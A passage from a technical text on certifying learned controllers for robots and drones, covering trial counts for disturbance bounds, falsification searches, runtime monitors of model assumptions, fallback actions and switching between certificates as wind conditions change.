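The formula applies only when there are no exceedances. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a rule for tests with failures. After k failures in N independent runs, it models the probability that a new run is safe with a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. The 5th percentile of this distribution is the safety level the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence. Setting k = 0 gives the formula above. One exceedance raises the number of trials required for a 0.1 per cent rate from 2,995 to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,290.

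The engineer has to decide in advance how many exceedances to allow, because adding trials after each failure until the total looks acceptable gives a bad bound several chances to pass. If the engineer raises D to cover an exceedance, the new bound has to be tested with new trials, because the old ones influenced the choice of D.

### When samples depend on each other

An hour of flight logged at 10 Hz gives 36,000 samples. If they were independent, an hour without an exceedance would support a rate below 0.008 per cent. But if gusts last 10 seconds, the hour contains only about 360 independent samples, and the rate it supports is

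1 − 0.05^(1/360) = 0.0083, or roughly 0.8 per cent.

The evidence is about a hundred times weaker than the sample count suggests. An hour of flight contains 360 ten-second gusts, and an hour without a gust above the bound cannot rule out an average of three an hour, or 0.83 per cent. Logging at 100 Hz would not help, because it would not add gusts. To show that fewer than 0.1 per cent of gusts exceed the bound, the drone has to fly through 2,995 gusts without an exceedance, which takes 8.3 hours.

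The engineer can use the logs to estimate how much correlation reduces the effective sample size. If successive samples have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of ρ with each further time step, n samples estimate an average about as precisely as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.98, the 36,000 samples are equivalent to about 364 independent ones. This is only a rough guide for rare gusts, which may cluster differently from ordinary ones.

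Slower changes can weaken the evidence further. If gust strength depends mainly on the day's weather, all flights on the same day face similar gusts. Ten test days without an exceedance then show only that exceedances would occur on fewer than 26 per cent of days, however many flights the drone makes each day.

### Searching for violations

Random trials estimate how often violations happen, but they are a poor way to find rare ones. Falsification is a deliberate search for a counterexample. It resembles the earlier search for the smallest deviation that breaks a trained policy, but it varies the sequence of disturbances instead of the system's parameters.

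For the drone, a sequence could be one push of between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s² for each tenth of a second of an emergency stop. In random sequences the pushes partly cancel, so the longest stop from 2 m/s in a thousand trials is typically about 0.7 m. The worst sequence pushes the drone down throughout, and stopping then takes 0.8 m. If a software error made it start braking at 0.75 m, the drone would almost certainly pass all thousand random trials.

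Searching for unsafe runs within the disturbance bound D tests the certificate, because any such run would contradict the proof. *MADR* (2025) simulated 100,000 quadrotor flights past a pillar under disturbances such as wind. Its learned safety controller kept 98.9 per cent of them safe, compared with 86.6 per cent for an earlier method. To test the bound itself, the engineer searches the operating domain for a disturbance larger than D. They could vary the wind direction, height and load in a detailed simulation, or fly the real drone where the air is likely to be worst.

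Another approach is to train an adversary. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) did this for a small simulated aircraft that a neural network steers along a path. A second network chose errors in six aerodynamic coefficients, within limits on their size and rate of change that came from flight data. The aircraft's maximum distance from its path averaged 6.50 m over 1,000 trials with random errors, and 8.02 m, or 23 per cent more, with the adversary's errors. In an example flight, the adversary mostly held the errors at their limits, but made some of them oscillate as the aircraft came out of a turn. A safety corridor sized from the random trials would have been too narrow. It might need to be wider still, because the adversary had trained against a different controller and may have missed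 weaknesses specific to this one.

A violation is more urgent if it is likely to occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. As *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains, this method trains an adversary by reinforcement learning and needs a probability model of the disturbances, from experts or data. If that model underestimates the probability of strong gusts, the search may rank a serious failure too low.

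### What an empty search shows

When a search finds no violation, the strength of that evidence depends on the search method. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) compared several methods on standard test problems. The table shows results for three problems with neural-network controllers, with ten runs per method. FReaK is an existing tool that fits a simpler model of the system and searches that model for violations. Random sampling and FReaK could use up to 1,500 simulations per run, and the language model up to 100.

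| Problem | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controller (NN) | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Neural controller, another requirement (NNx) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Steam condenser | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Although 15,000 random simulations of the steam condenser found no violation, FReaK needed only 45 on average to find one. The random simulations show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.02 per cent of inputs drawn that way cause a violation, but they can't rule one out. The language model found a violation on its first attempt in every NNx run but did worse than random sampling on NN, so an engineer should use more than one method.

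One way to check a search is to run it on a problem with a known worst case. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) compared several attack strategies with a mathematically derived worst case. No attack exceeded that value, and the derived worst-case attack reached it exactly. For the drone, a good search should find the 0.8 m stop. If it reports 0.7 m as the worst case, its failure to find violations elsewhere is weak evidence that none exist.

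A search can also stop too early. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that falsification tends to settle on one type of failure, so the engineer should search again after fixing it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) measures how well the tested points cover the range of inputs. An assessor can ask for a coverage figure like this, along with the search method, the number of simulations and the limits on the disturbances.

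### Bounds fitted in simulation

A simulator contains only the disturbances programmed into it. If it draws gusts of up to 1 m/s², a million simulated flights will give a bound close to 1 m/s², and held-out simulated flights will confirm that bound even if real gusts are stronger. Controllers trained in simulation have a similar limit. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) trains a quadrotor policy on a wide range of simulated disturbances, but states that it does not consider values outside that range.

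The engineer can measure the simulator's error by replaying the commands from real flights, restarting the simulation from the measured state at every step. If the simulated drone's acceleration differs from the certificate's model by at most 1 m/s², and the real drone's differs from the simulated one's by at most 0.6 m/s², then the real drone's differs from the model by at most 1.6 m/s². The 0.6 m/s² comes from real flights, so it needs the same held-out runs and trial counts as any other measured bound.

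Hardware tests should also deliberately violate the simulator's simplifying assumptions. So and colleagues trained safety filters for a four-legged robot in a simulation where a nearby drone flew in a straight line at constant speed. In the hardware test, a real drone made random turns towards the robot. In one comparison, when the drone turned into the robot's path, a filter based on reachability analysis failed to prevent a collision, while their budget-based filter prevented it.

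### Bounds fitted under an old controller

A bound estimated from flight logs can fail under a new controller, as in the earlier example with the wrong control sign. The new controller may fly faster or closer to walls, where the model's errors are larger.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also give a less extreme case, in which a simulated robot crosses a maze of 17 round obstacles. The model's error is largest close to the obstacles, so it depends on how near the filter lets the robot go. The bound was meant to hold for the whole run in 90 per cent of runs. When it was calibrated once and never updated, it held in only 66.8 per cent. Recalibrating after each change of the filter raised this to 87.2 per cent, which was still too low because each new bound changed the filter again. No run left the safe region in either case, so a test that counted only crashes would have missed the problem.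 A single calibration worked well on a balancing pendulum, which shows that some changes of controller do little harm.

Their remedy is to add an allowance for the change. If r is the old bound and q is the bound that new data from the old controller support, the new bound r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the model error can grow for each unit of change in the bound. For the drone, with r = 1.5 m/s², q = 1.7 m/s² and κ = 0.3, the smallest solution is 1.79 m/s². In the maze, this method achieved 99.8 per cent coverage, so the allowance was larger than necessary. Deriving κ requires limits on how sharply the real dynamics can change, and the result grows exponentially with the length of a run. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the same idea where other agents react to the robot, so that every policy update also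 changes their behaviour.

For a long flight, it may be easier to collect new data with the new controller and filter running. The count towards 3,000 trials then restarts from zero. Some of the new flights should begin in states that the filter is likely to cause. *Intervention-Robust VLA* similarly adds demonstrations from such states to its training data, because reproducing the exact mix of states in advance is generally infeasible.

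### Signs of a bad bound

Raising D is often the wrong response to a failed test. In the cruise-control study, 97.5 per cent of the errors above D occurred while the lead car was accelerating or braking. Adding three possible lead-car motions to the prediction (braking at 4 m/s², steady speed and accelerating at 2 m/s²) cut the largest error from about 0.41 to 0.0035. This reduction was measured on episodes already recorded, so the improved model still needs to be tested on fresh data.

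In the same study, a margin of 0.45 was larger than any error in the 120 episodes, but the car still broke the following-distance rule in nine of them. The safety theorem requires a margin about 1.8 times the error bound. The theorem also assumes that the filter's emergency braking satisfies the same safety condition, which is not always true.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
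| Exceedances cluster in one manoeuvre, place or type of weather | The model leaves out an effect | Model the effect or give it its own bound |
| The bound keeps rising with each new run or site | The data do not yet capture the variation between runs | Collect more runs, not longer ones |
| Most errors have the same sign | The model is biased, for instance by a wrong mass | Correct the model before refitting the bound |
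| Errors grow with the command | The mass or actuator strength is wrong | Use a range of parameters |
| Most steps pass but most runs fail | The bound covers single steps, and runs contain many | Set the bound from the largest error in each run |
| Exceedances begin after a software update | The new controller visits different states | Collect new data or add an allowance |
| The system breaks a safety rule while errors stay within D | Delay, actuator limits or a mistake in the certificate | Check the proof's other assumptions before changing D |
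| The largest error is far below D | The tests are too mild or D is too cautious | Test harsher conditions before lowering D |
| D equals the simulator's largest gust or the most the task allows | Somebody chose D without evidence about the real disturbance | Ask for flight data |

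## Checking the assumptions during operation

A bound that passed every test can still fail in operation, because the wind, load or battery may leave the tested range. A monitor is software that compares the system's measured behaviour with the certificate's assumptions and triggers a fallback action, such as emergency braking, when the two no longer match. It must do this while the system can still reach a safe state.

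### Comparing each step with the model

The simplest monitor compares the measured motion with the predicted motion. Suppose the drone is sinking at 2 m/s and is commanded to brake at 4 m/s², and its certificate assumes a disturbance of at most D = 1.5 m/s². Over the next tenth of a second, the drone's speed should fall by between 0.25 and 0.55 m/s. If it falls by only 0.15 m/s, the downward disturbance was 2.5 m/s², which exceeds D, so the proof no longer applies.

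*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks automatically from a safety proof. A theorem prover does the difficult reasoning in advance, so the checks need only simple arithmetic at run time. The paper's example is a water tank whose controller sets the inflow at least once every ε seconds. If the tank has a capacity of m litres and contains x litres, the proof allows an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε litres per second. A controller monitor checks each command against this limit and replaces any command that exceeds it. A model monitor checks that the new water level equals the old level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time, within a tolerance for effects the model omits.

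Checking only whether the tank has overflowed would be too late, and even the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks whether any deviation within a second, looser bound could make the system unsafe before the next check. Suppose the drone is sinking at 2 m/s at a height of 1.2 m, and the learned controller proposes not to brake for another 0.1 s. With a disturbance of 1.5 m/s², the drone would then be at 0.99 m and need 0.92 m to stop, so the certificate permits the command. If the prediction monitor allows for 2.5 m/s² during that step, the drone would need 1.01 m to stop, which is more than it would have left, so it has to brake now.

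None of this requires access to the controller's inner workings, so it also suits neural networks. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Reinforcement Learning*, Mitsch proposes using the same formulas in training, so that the learned controller rarely needs correcting. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) also generate the control software from the verified model. Verified monitors then only have to check at run time whether the physical environment matches the model. The team tested the result on ordinary robot hardware.

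Measurement noise limits what a single comparison can show. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05 m/s, the disturbance calculated over a tenth of a second can be wrong by 1 m/s². A calculated value of 2 m/s² could then come from a real disturbance of 1 m/s², which the certificate covers, or one of 3 m/s², which it does not. Averaging over half a second cuts the error to 0.2 m/s², but the drone, descending at 2 m/s, sinks a metre in that time.

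### The probability that the bound still holds

In 2017, Fisac and colleagues dealt with this uncertainty by calculating a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. From the estimate and uncertainty that their Gaussian process gives, the monitor calculates

λ(x) = Pr(the disturbance at x lies within the bound, given all measurements so far).

λ(x) is a posterior probability, meaning one that takes the new measurements into account. When the engineer first computes the bound, λ equals a chosen value p at every state (0.95 in the experiments). The engineer also chooses a threshold λ₀ below p. The learned controller may act only while V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀. Otherwise the filter applies the computed safe action.

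If the probability λ that a bound of ±1.5 m/s² contains the disturbance is 95 per cent and the estimate is zero, the standard deviation is 0.77 m/s². We assume, as the team did, that the uncertainty stays the same as new measurements move the estimate downward. λ then falls to 90 per cent after a shift of 0.5 m/s², 74 per cent after 1 m/s² and 50 per cent after 1.5 m/s². With a threshold of λ₀ = 0.8, the filter intervenes after a shift of about 0.85 m/s². It therefore acts before the estimate reaches the bound, but it also intervenes in some cases where the real disturbance would have stayed within the bound.

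A threshold close to p triggers the safe action after minor deviations, while a low threshold lets the drone continue even when the bound has probably failed. The engineer can also raise p, but this enlarges the bound and shrinks the safe set.

The resulting guarantee is local. At the current state, the safe action keeps V from falling with probability at least λ, but the guarantee does not cover the rest of the flight. Fisac and colleagues also define a stronger test, based on their theorem that the bound only has to hold along one surface inside the safe set. It calculates the probability that a surface where the bound holds exists between the drone's state and the edge of the safe set. The available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once, too few to cover many surfaces, so the experiments used the local test.

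### Three quadrotor experiments

The team tested the method on real quadrotors learning to fly up and down between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. Motion-capture cameras measured their position and speed.

In the first experiment, the certificate used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² and the controller was untrained. Starting in mid-air, the controller let the quadrotor fall until the filter commanded full thrust at the edge of the safe set, stopping it just above the floor. The filter then kept intervening, which slowed the learning because the controller learned little from flight it wasn't commanding. After about 40 seconds the controller could climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed a path between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The quadrotor never crashed. The monitor was off throughout, so this experiment supports the filter and its bound rather than the monitor.

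The second experiment started with the same bound, but the software recalculated it from flight data. After 10 seconds, it fitted a new bound and took about two seconds to compute a new safe set, which was too permissive. The measured disturbances soon came close to the edge of the new bound, λ fell, and the filter repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A second fit, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size, and the monitor did not intervene again. The team reports no comparison flight without the monitor, so we cannot tell whether the permissive set would have led to a crash.

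The third experiment did include that comparison. It used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 m/s², which easily covered the model's normal errors. About 45 seconds into the flight, the team switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upward. The quadrotor used some of its control effort to hold its position against the wind, and this disturbed its vertical motion. Without the monitor, it hit the floor repeatedly. With the monitor, the filter took over as the quadrotor approached the floor and kept it out of the disturbed air. The filter did so again when the planned path returned there.

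The fan was a favourable test in one respect because its effect grew as the quadrotor descended, producing a mild discrepancy that could be detected before the dangerous one. A downdraught with a sharp edge would give less warning.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Some of the assumptions behind a certificate matter only in certain situations. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, discusses an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its certificate always assumes an accurate model of the vehicle's motion and bounded errors in locating the pipeline. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the certificate also assumes that the detection is real and the measured distance is accurate. If the vehicle has not detected an obstacle, the certificate instead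 assumes that it hasn't missed one. Requiring every assumption to hold at all times would cause needless alarms.

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine the monitors' outputs into one number. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it so that an assumption given 80 per cent confidence holds about 80 per cent of the time. Finally, they combine the confidences according to how the proof uses the assumptions.

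If the proof needs two assumptions, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying the confidences gives 0.72. An equally weighted average gives 0.85, which is more than the confidence in the weaker assumption. The average can be badly misleading, because it is 0.5 when one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly fails, even though the proof then guarantees nothing. A more cautious rule squares the product, which gives 0.52 in the first example.

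Multiplying the confidences gives the exact probability that all the assumptions hold only if the assumptions are independent. With two confidences of 0.9, the error is small, because the product is 0.81 and the true probability must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. With ten assumptions at 0.9 each, the product is 0.35, but the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.9. Assumptions about the same component can fail together, as when murky water causes several kinds of sonar error at once, so it makes sense to monitor them together.

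Ruchkin and colleagues tested the rules on a simple car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle tracking a pipeline. Each had a neural controller and two monitored assumptions. The table shows how well each number predicted whether the system would stay safe. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the observed frequency of safety. The ranking score is the chance that a safe case gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

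| Basis of the confidence | Calibration error, car | Ranking score, car | Calibration error, underwater vehicle | Ranking score, underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Second assumption only | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.807 |
| Squared product | 0.213 | 0.784 | 0.239 | 0.821 |

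The product did better than either monitor alone, but it still ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. For safety, overconfidence is worse than underconfidence. On the underwater vehicle, the product overstated the chance of safety by 0.18 in its worst range, while the squared product did not overstate it in any range. On the car, squaring barely reduced the worst overstatement, from 0.180 to 0.175.

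If the combined monitor never overestimates the chance that the assumptions hold, it never overestimates the chance of safety either, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold. It can underestimate the chance of safety, since a system often stays safe after an assumption fails.

### Checking a neural certificate ahead of the current state

Checking a neural certificate at every state can take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the certificate during operation, and only where the system could go next. At each step, the monitor uses the model and the limits on the control input to compute a region containing every state the system could reach within a fixed time. It then checks the certificate's conditions on the part of the certificate's boundary inside this region.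 If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action.

The required lookahead depends on how long the fail-safe action takes. If that is h seconds and observations arrive every τ seconds, the check has to cover the next

2τ + h

seconds. One interval passes while the monitor computes the answer, and the answer then has to remain valid until the next one arrives. The example drone needs 0.8 s for an emergency stop and updates ten times a second, so it would have to look one second ahead. Every check also has to finish within a tenth of a second.

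The experiments simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 s. A conventional tool took 50 seconds to verify a small certificate network over the whole state space, and did not finish within two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor's check took less than 16 ms per step on average, even when predicting 20 seconds ahead. This average is well within the control interval, but the guarantee depends on the slowest check, and checks can take longer near the edge of the certified region.

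With the eight-layer network, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs using a 4-second lookahead and in 164 using a 20-second lookahead. A longer lookahead gives more time to react, but it also covers more states that the satellite will never reach, so some of these alarms would be unnecessary.

This monitor checks the certificate but does not check the disturbance bound. It uses the system model to predict the reachable region, so an unexpectedly strong disturbance could push the satellite into states that the monitor has not checked. The drone would still need to compare its measured and predicted motion separately.

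### Adapting the threshold of a learned filter

The value function inside a filter can also be a neural network, whose errors grow in unfamiliar conditions. A common precaution is to switch to a backup controller when the predicted safety value of the next action falls below a fixed threshold. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust this threshold according to the filter's recent errors.

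After each step, the software recalculates the safety value using the new observation. If the prediction was too high, the difference is the error. The threshold includes an allowance based on past errors, and the software adjusts this allowance with the same kind of adaptive rule as the conformal bounds described earlier. With the settings in one experiment (a target error rate of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05), five misses in a row force a switch to the backup controller.

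In the first test, a simulated car used overhead images to steer around two obstacles. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

| Conditions | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, adaptive threshold | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed errors | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
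| Random steering errors | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

In a harder driving task of 1,000 steps, the car took 140 unsafe steps per run with the fixed threshold and between 20 and 54 with the adaptive one, depending on the target error rate. Both filters interfered heavily, and the car reached about one goal per run with either, compared with nearly six without a filter.

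The main weakness of this evidence is that "unsafe" here means a low value of the learned safety function, not a collision. The same function supplies much of the recalculated value used to measure the errors. If it gives a high value to a dangerous state both before and after a step, the threshold will not move. The guarantee, like that of the adaptive conformal bounds, covers only the long-run share of errors. The backup controller has no safety proof.

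### Late, false and missing alarms

A monitor cannot help if its alarm comes too late for the drone to stop. If the drone is sinking at a steady 2 m/s when it enters a downdraught of 2.5 m/s², and the monitor takes 0.3 s to detect it, the drone sinks 0.6 m before the alarm and then needs another 1.33 m to stop, as calculated earlier. If it enters the downdraught at a height of 1 m, which a certificate with D = 1.5 m/s² permits, even an instant alarm comes too late. A monitor therefore cannot replace a larger bound for sudden disturbances near the ground.

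Making the monitor more sensitive causes false alarms. If it checks ten times a second and each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the drone will have about 36 an hour. Requiring three exceedances in a row would almost eliminate them if the errors were independent, but it would delay a real alarm by 0.2 s, or 0.4 m of descent. Consecutive errors are usually similar, so the benefit would be smaller in practice. Operators may ignore or disable a monitor that keeps interrupting flights for no visible reason.

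A violated certificate condition is often a poor sign of immediate danger. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, tested a learned controller and barrier function on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The drone was outside the unsafe region 94 per cent of the time, but the barrier function's rate condition held only 45 per cent of the time. An alarm for every violation would have been on for more than half the flight. One of their monitors instead estimates the time until the drone reaches a violation, so the engineer can set the alarm to sound when that time falls below a chosen threshold.

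Some failures do not show up in the measurements. If the altimeter always reads 0.1 m too high, every measured change in height is still correct, so comparing predicted and measured motion does not reveal the error. Detecting it takes a second sensor or a known reference height. The underwater vehicle has the same problem, because its monitor can only estimate the true distance to an obstacle from sonar data. The assumption derived for the taxiing aeroplane discussed earlier avoids this problem because it concerns only the network's outputs.

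Other assumptions remain untested until the system needs them. The drone's certificate assumes the drone can brake at 4 m/s², but a gentle flight never needs braking that hard, so a weak battery can go unnoticed until an emergency stop. A short burst of full thrust at a safe height would test the assumption before each descent.

### Fallbacks that need the broken assumption

When the monitor raises an alarm, the proof behind the fallback has often failed too. In the method of Fisac and colleagues, the safe action comes from the same value function and disturbance bound that the alarm has put in doubt. They apply the action with the greatest predicted gain in safety, rather than the smallest correction the proof would allow, because the extra margin helps if the model is wrong. This was enough in the fan experiment, because climbing was the right response however strong the disturbance was.

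The strongest correction would do the most harm if the model had the wrong sign for the control, as in the earlier counterexample. Mitsch and Platzer similarly guarantee their fallback only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit. Without that limit, the monitor can still detect a deviation when it takes measurements, but the fallback is not guaranteed to work.

A fallback should depend on as few of the monitored assumptions as possible. For a drone, full upward thrust requires working rotors and a correct estimate of which way is up, but not an accurate altimeter or wind model. Hovering at exactly 1 m also requires the altimeter, so it is a poor response to an alarm about height readings. If the alarm concerns the rotors, the drone needs a fallback that does not use them, such as a parachute. The engineer can test each fallback by breaking the assumption whose failure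 triggers it, for instance by adding weight or a false height offset in a simulation, and checking that the fallback still works.

### What to do after an alarm

The first response is usually to retreat to a state with more margin, which for the drone means climbing. This works well when the disturbance is confined to one place, such as the air in front of the fan or beside a tall building. Retreating also leaves more time for the slower responses.

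The system can then enlarge the bound. Fisac and colleagues note that recomputing a safe set usually takes seconds or minutes, and sometimes has to happen offline, so the drone should wait at a safe height meanwhile. Repairing a disturbance box during operation does the same thing faster. The new bound must still leave a safe set that allows the task. It can also be wrong if it is based on only a few seconds of data, as the second quadrotor experiment shows.

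If the larger bound does not allow the original task, the operator can restrict it, for instance by having the drone descend more slowly, deliver its parcel at another site or wait for calmer air. A drone with several certificates prepared in advance might switch to a more cautious one.

Stopping is the last resort, and it needs planning because a stopped system is not always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. A drone cannot hover forever, and landing directly below may take it through the air that caused the alarm. The operator should choose a landing place before the flight and keep enough battery to reach it.

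The engineer must also decide when the learned controller may resume. Fisac and colleagues let it resume as soon as the posterior probability recovers and the drone is inside the safe set, which avoids long interruptions but can send the drone back towards the same hazard. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues instead keeps reporting a violation once it has found one. For the drone, a reasonable compromise is to resume flying elsewhere but keep the affected area closed until someone has explained the alarm.

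Mitsch and Platzer point out that frequent alarms mean the model needs revising. If the learned controller or its certificate is at fault, the recorded states can also be used as training data. Yu and colleagues retrained their drone's controller and barrier function on 548 states that a monitor had flagged, which raised the share of time outside the unsafe region from 93.99 to 99.13 per cent. Retraining on 878 states from runs that had reached the unsafe region raised it to only 96.61 per cent. The certificate violations were therefore useful for repair even though many of them did not lead to danger. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the repaired controller, so it needs fresh tests and data, like any other new controller.

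## Deciding whether the bound should change with operating conditions

The disturbances acting on a drone depend on where and when it flies. Suppose they stay below 0.5 m/s² in open air but reach 1.5 m/s² beside tall buildings. The engineer can use the larger bound everywhere or let the bound change with the conditions. The same choice arises for a car on wet and dry roads, and for a robot arm with and without a load.

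### The case for a single bound

A single bound is simpler to prove, test and explain. The system doesn't have to identify its current conditions, which it could get wrong, or switch certificates while moving. All the data serve as evidence for the same number. The drone loses little with a single bound, since at 2 m/s it needs 0.8 m to stop instead of 0.57 m, and few tasks depend on the 23 cm difference.

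A fixed worst-case bound restricts the system much more when the worst conditions come close to what the system can withstand. With downdraughts of 3 m/s² beside the buildings, the drone would have to allow 2 m for stopping even in open air. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone descending through five windy gates in *LBA-CBF*. A filter based on worst-case bounds on wind and drag kept the drone safe in all 26 flights, but only because it climbed out of the arena within 0.35 s and did not return.

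The bound is easy to adjust for conditions that cannot change during a trip. If the drone collects its parcel on the ground and cannot drop it, the operator can weigh the parcel and load the matching certificate before take-off. Adjusting the bound is hard when a condition changes while the system is moving.

### Certificates computed for a range of bounds

Computing a new safe set can take minutes, which is too long in flight. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, therefore compute the certificates for a whole range of bounds in advance. They add the bound to the state as an extra variable β that never changes:

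x′ = f(x, u, d), β′ = 0.

A neural network learns the value function V for every combination of x and β, and the system looks up V at the current β while running. The drone's stopping formula already works this way, with D as β. At a height of 1.2 m and a speed of 2 m/s, V (the height left after a worst-case stop) is 0.63 m for D = 0.5 m/s² and 0.4 m for D = 1.5 m/s².

The parameter can also describe the strength of the controls, the position of a drifting landing pad or the size of an obstacle. In the largest example, the network handled nine state variables and three parameters, far too many to compute on a grid. For a smaller problem, training took 75 minutes, hardly longer than for a single fixed parameter value. Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the learned sets.

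In one simulation, a vehicle is avoiding a pursuer when an engine failure cuts its maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. With the old certificate, the vehicle continues towards its goal, starts to evade too late and collides. With the updated certificate, it evades at once and narrowly escapes. The updated certificate does not guarantee this escape, because the failure has already put the vehicle outside the new safe set, where the pursuer could force a collision. The vehicle escapes because its engine recovers in time.

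### Why the switch must come before the wind

The same can happen to the example drone. At a height of 0.6 m, descending at 2 m/s, it is safe for D = 0.5 m/s² but not for D = 1.5 m/s². If the stronger wind arrives at that moment, the drone brakes at only 2.5 m/s² and hits the ground at √(4 − 2 × 2.5 × 0.6) = 1 m/s, even with a perfect wind sensor and an instant switch to the larger bound.

The drone needs a warning. While the air is still calm it can brake at 3.5 m/s² or more. After braking over a distance s, its height is 0.6 − s and its squared speed is 4 − 7s. It is safe for the stronger wind once

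0.6 − s ≥ (4 − 7s)/5, or s ≥ 0.5 m.

That takes 0.37 s, so the software has to switch at least that long before the wind arrives, or never let the drone get so low at that speed.

Naive switching is flawed because each certificate in the family assumes that the present bound β will stay constant (β′ = 0). That assumption may fail when, for example, a drone is flying towards a windy place.

### Treating change over space as change over time

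*From Space to Time* replaces the constant bound with a growing one. If the disturbance changes by at most L per metre and the drone moves at speed v, the disturbance changes by at most r = Lv per second along the drone's path. The method computes certificates in which the bound grows at a constant rate r until it reaches its worst-case value. From the present level D, that takes at least

(D_max − D)/r

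seconds. A state counts as safe if the drone can reach a refuge within that time without hitting anything. A refuge is a region where the drone can stay safe even under the worst-case disturbance, such as the open air above a city.

For the example drone, a hover is a refuge because the rotors can hold it there against any disturbance below 4 m/s². If the current bound is 0.5 m/s² and the worst case is 1.5 m/s², the height the drone needs to stop from 2 m/s depends on how fast the bound can grow.

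| Growth of the bound (m/s² per second) | Height needed to stop from 2 m/s (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 (naive switching) | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| Instant (worst case everywhere) | 0.80 |

From 0.6 m, the drone can handle growth of up to about 0.8 m/s² per second. So if the wind changes gradually, the method recovers most of the height that a worst-case bound would waste.

The paper tests the method on a simulated drone flying between buildings, with wind that strengthens towards the bottom of each street. Each flight had ten goals and lasted up to 1,000 control steps. The controller ran 40 times a second but received wind measurements only four times a second. The naive filter had certificates for five constant bounds, one for each, and always used the smallest bound that exceeded the measured wind. The space-to-time filter had certificates for five growth rates, one for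 each. The table gives averages over 50 flights.

| Filter | Flights with a safety violation | Mean closest distance to each goal | Mean steps flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive switching | 96% | 1.09 | 415 |
| Worst-case bound everywhere | 0% | 1.95 | 1,000 |
| Space-to-time | 2% | 0.78 | 993 |
| Naive switching, learned certificate | 90% | 1.19 | 472 |
| Space-to-time, learned certificate | 34% | 1.02 | 781 |

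The worst-case filter was safe, but the drone often never left its starting region. Naive switching let the drone descend into the streets, where it crashed. The space-to-time filter came closest to the goals, probably in part because a crashed drone cannot approach its remaining goals. With one violation in 50 flights, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9 per cent, which is still far below 96 per cent.

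The 34 per cent for the learned version comes mostly from errors in the neural network that approximates the value function. Many of these violations happened outside the windy areas. When the team made the filter more cautious about the wind, the learned version crashed slightly more often. They suspect the drone then spent more time hovering high up, where the network was less accurate. The exact version needs a grid, which is practical only up to about five or six state variables, so designers of larger systems have to use a learned certificate and either accept its errors or verify it separately.

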